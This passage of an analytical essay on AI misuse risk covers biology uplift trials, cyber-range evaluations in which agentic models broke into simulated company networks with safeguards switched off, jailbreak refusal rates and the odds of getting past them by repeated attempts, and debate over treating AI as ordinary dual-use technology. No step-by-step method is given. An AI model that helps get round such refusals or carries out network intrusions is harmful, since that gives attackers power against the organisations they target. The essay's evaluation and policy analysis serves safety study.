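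The trial can't exclude a sizeable effect. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also left out important parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so its result may overstate or understate how much the models would help in an actual attack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models, more practised users or systems connected to automated laboratories. The models tested are also well over a year old, and a superintelligence might explain each step far more clearly or find a method that needed less skill.

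### Breaking into a simulated company

Evidence from computer security suggests the opposite. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

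According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9 notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Results were more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on "hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any "elite" challenges, the top category.

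The systems in the Zero Energy test acted as agents, choosing actions and adjusting to the results for hours, so the test doesn't show that a system that only answered questions could give its user the same power. A user who had to type in its suggestions one at a time would be slower and might make mistakes. But the models in the test needed no lasting goals of their own to pursue the aim the testers gave them, and a criminal with the same access could give them a different one.

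The public doesn't have the same access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also watches for suspicious patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

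The two bodies of evidence are fairly consistent. AI has added most to its users' power in work done entirely on computers, and much less in work that depends on a novice's manual skill. This suggests that a superintelligence without agency would be most dangerous in fields where a person can easily carry out its answers.

### The objection that this is ordinary dual-use technology

This danger may not be specific to AI, since knives, chemistry and the internet also help people do both good and harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models, but say this makes bioterrorism no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. Existing defences, such as restricting dangerous materials, work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

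Nielsen largely agrees that his concern is really about scientific ingenuity that people put to destructive use, and that AI matters because it could supply so much of it so quickly. AI also differs from most dangerous tools in three ways: a single system can help with many kinds of harm, people can copy it at almost no cost, and it may keep improving after governments have written rules for it. Uranium, by contrast, is scarce, heavy and hard to enrich.

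Whether to call this an AI risk affects the choice of remedy, but not the number of holders or what each could do. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument about that choice. A model that writes a persuasive email often can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the harmful part of the scheme is outside the email. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft regardless of what wrote the message. A model given full information about its user might detect the scheme, but collecting all that private information would create a new security risk.

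### The objection that a person with a tool is an agent

Another reply is that the danger in these examples still involves an agent. The intelligence agency and its software together have capability, plans and strategic awareness, so the combination still meets Carlsmith's three conditions.

That is true, but leaving goals out of a superintelligent system still does not guarantee safety, because the people who use it have goals. If the relevant agent is the person and the machine together, no design for the machine alone can guarantee that the agent is harmless.

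Whether a person or the system does the planning still matters for prevention. Governments have long experience deterring, watching and arresting people, and conspirators have to talk to each other and buy things, which can give them away. A person can also direct only so much work at once, whereas an autonomous system could run thousands of operations in parallel. These are good reasons to prefer a system that leaves the planning to people. They are weakest when the planner is someone like a leader of Aum Shinrikyo, who expects the world to end and doesn't much fear prison.

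### The objection that society can adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Nielsen that power matters more than intelligence, but they are much more optimistic about controlling it. They think people who work with AI will remain roughly as capable as AI alone in most fields, and that important institutions will adopt AI slowly. They recommend resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand attacks and recover from them. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, since that would concentrate power and fail badly if the technology leaked.

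The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Misuse doesn't depend on whether AI spreads slowly, as the two authors acknowledge in a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, but an attacker can start using it the same day. The two authors say the outcome will depend on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

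The history of computer security supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders used them to test their own systems first, which made software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful for a while, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) likewise says that progress in AI changes the calculation for every organisation.

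They also argue that restricting access gains only a few months, because freely available models are that far behind the best ones. Those months are valuable mainly for what people do with them. In one version of the example with holders, only 1,000 people have a dangerous system for the first six months of a year, and 100,000 have it for the rest. Without any defence, the risk for the year is still over 99%. If people spend the first six months building a defence that stops 99.9% of later attempts, the risk falls to about 5%, nearly all of it from the first half of the year.

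Some defences take much longer than six months. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Nielsen's example of a danger that society has learned to live with is fire, which anyone can start at no cost. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. People developed those protections over thousands of years, and he doubts that institutions could respond in time if something a few orders of magnitude more destructive appeared suddenly.

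Nielsen accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working for a while. He also considers the reply that someone in 5000 BCE would have thought humanity doomed if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Laws and institutions improved enough to prevent disaster, but they had thousands of years to do it.

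*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. That is reasonable for an essay about companies and consumers, but it excludes the systems that would matter most in a coup. Resilience against outside attackers relies on a government that wants to protect the public, so it protects people much less when those misusing the system run the government.
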